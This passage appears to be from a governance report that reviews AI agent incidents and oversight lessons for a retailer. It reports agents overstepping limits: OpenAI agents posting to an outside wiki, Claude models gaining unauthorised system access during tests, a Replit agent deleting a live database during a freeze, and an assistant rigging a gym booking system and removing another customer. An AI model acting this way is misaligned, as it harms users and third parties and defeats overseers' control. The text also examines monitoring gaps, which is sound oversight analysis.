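But OpenAI hasn't always told the public about incidents involving its agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then promised to publish rules on what it would disclose.

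The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One is to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government didn't release the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address the causes of the delay.

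iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that ministers also proposed a regulator that could penalise developers of the most advanced models for failing to disclose incidents rapidly. A retailer that only uses agents would apparently fall outside those rules. The government has also told its departments to complete a stocktake of their systems by March 2027, to find weaknesses that agents could exploit.

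### Anthropic and its outside testers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the tests took place in an outside partner's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic owned the models, but the conditions they worked in depended on the partner.

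The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It also reports that its pre-release checks of the models did not reveal any sign of misbehaviour this serious, and that it has since added tests for it.

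Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July disclosures. That may be true of its own computers, but it had let outsiders test models with reduced safeguards and relied largely on the test environment's settings to contain the models. Anthropic was responsible for overseeing the testers, and its oversight was too weak.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access for a test. The institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online.

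Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to check the environment before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it continuously. If a model goes beyond its limits, the monitoring should alert a person and end the exercise. The retailer could put similar duties in its contract with whoever builds its refund agents. For example, the contractor would have to show before each test that the agent can't reach the real payment system.

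Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move began in April, more than three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so it does not appear to have been a response to them. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It directed a company-wide effort that could take priority over other work, including research. Some researchers changed jobs for a time, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

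This is a rare public example of a central team with enough authority to take engineers from other departments. Anthropic admits that the team still missed the outside tests. A central unit naturally starts with the systems its own company runs, so someone has to ask specifically about agents that suppliers and contractors run.

In April Anthropic also froze changes to the environments in which it trains its models for about a month. The owners of those environments tested them and fixed the ones with problems, which made up over 10% of the total. Each fixed environment needed new certification before anyone could use it again. The retailer's risk chief and returns manager would divide the work of a pause in much the same way. However, Anthropic later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in use. It is now making warnings harder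 to dismiss, a remedy similar to OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

### Companies that use agents

The known cases at ordinary companies are simpler and provide less support for a central unit. A command centre might not have prevented the Air Canada chatbot's error about bereavement fares, which led to the 2024 ruling. A named person who regularly compared the chatbot's answers with the fare rules would have had a good chance of finding the mistake.

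In 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent still had permission to delete data, so the freeze was only an instruction. Removing the agent's permission to change the database would have protected the data whether or not anyone was watching.

In a case from August 2026, the agent didn't belong to the business it affected. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, reports that a customer asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't reverse what it had done.

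The gym could only control what its booking system accepted. It couldn't have put that assistant on a register or called its owner's manager. Customers may soon send their own agents to ask the retailer for refunds, and those won't be among the retailer's own 200 agents. The photograph rule for damage claims and the limits on refunds therefore have to apply to every request, whether a person or an agent makes it. Someone also has to look out for third parties, since a customer who loses a place on a waiting list may never learn why.

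### Who was in charge

These accounts don't establish which executive could have stopped the tests at OpenAI or Anthropic, or whether that person knew enough to do so. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to its leaders, and a board committee that oversees safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. It adds that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That wording doesn't specify who makes the decisions or when the group has to be involved.

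Outsiders can't be sure which safety teams exist. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). On 12 July, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (*OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until eight days later, so his departure can't have been a response to that discovery.

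The incidents therefore can't show whether a CIO, a risk chief or someone else should hold central authority. Counting the incidents a company reports is also no way to judge its oversight, because a company that never searches for them will have far fewer to report. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for past misbehaviour.

The retailer can at least keep a better record of its own. For every serious alarm, it should write down who saw it, what they knew, who had the authority to stop the agents, and why that person did or didn't stop them. If an on-call clerk lets the refund agents keep running one Saturday, the entry should include her name and her reason, and the returns manager should read it on Monday alongside the previous month's alarms.
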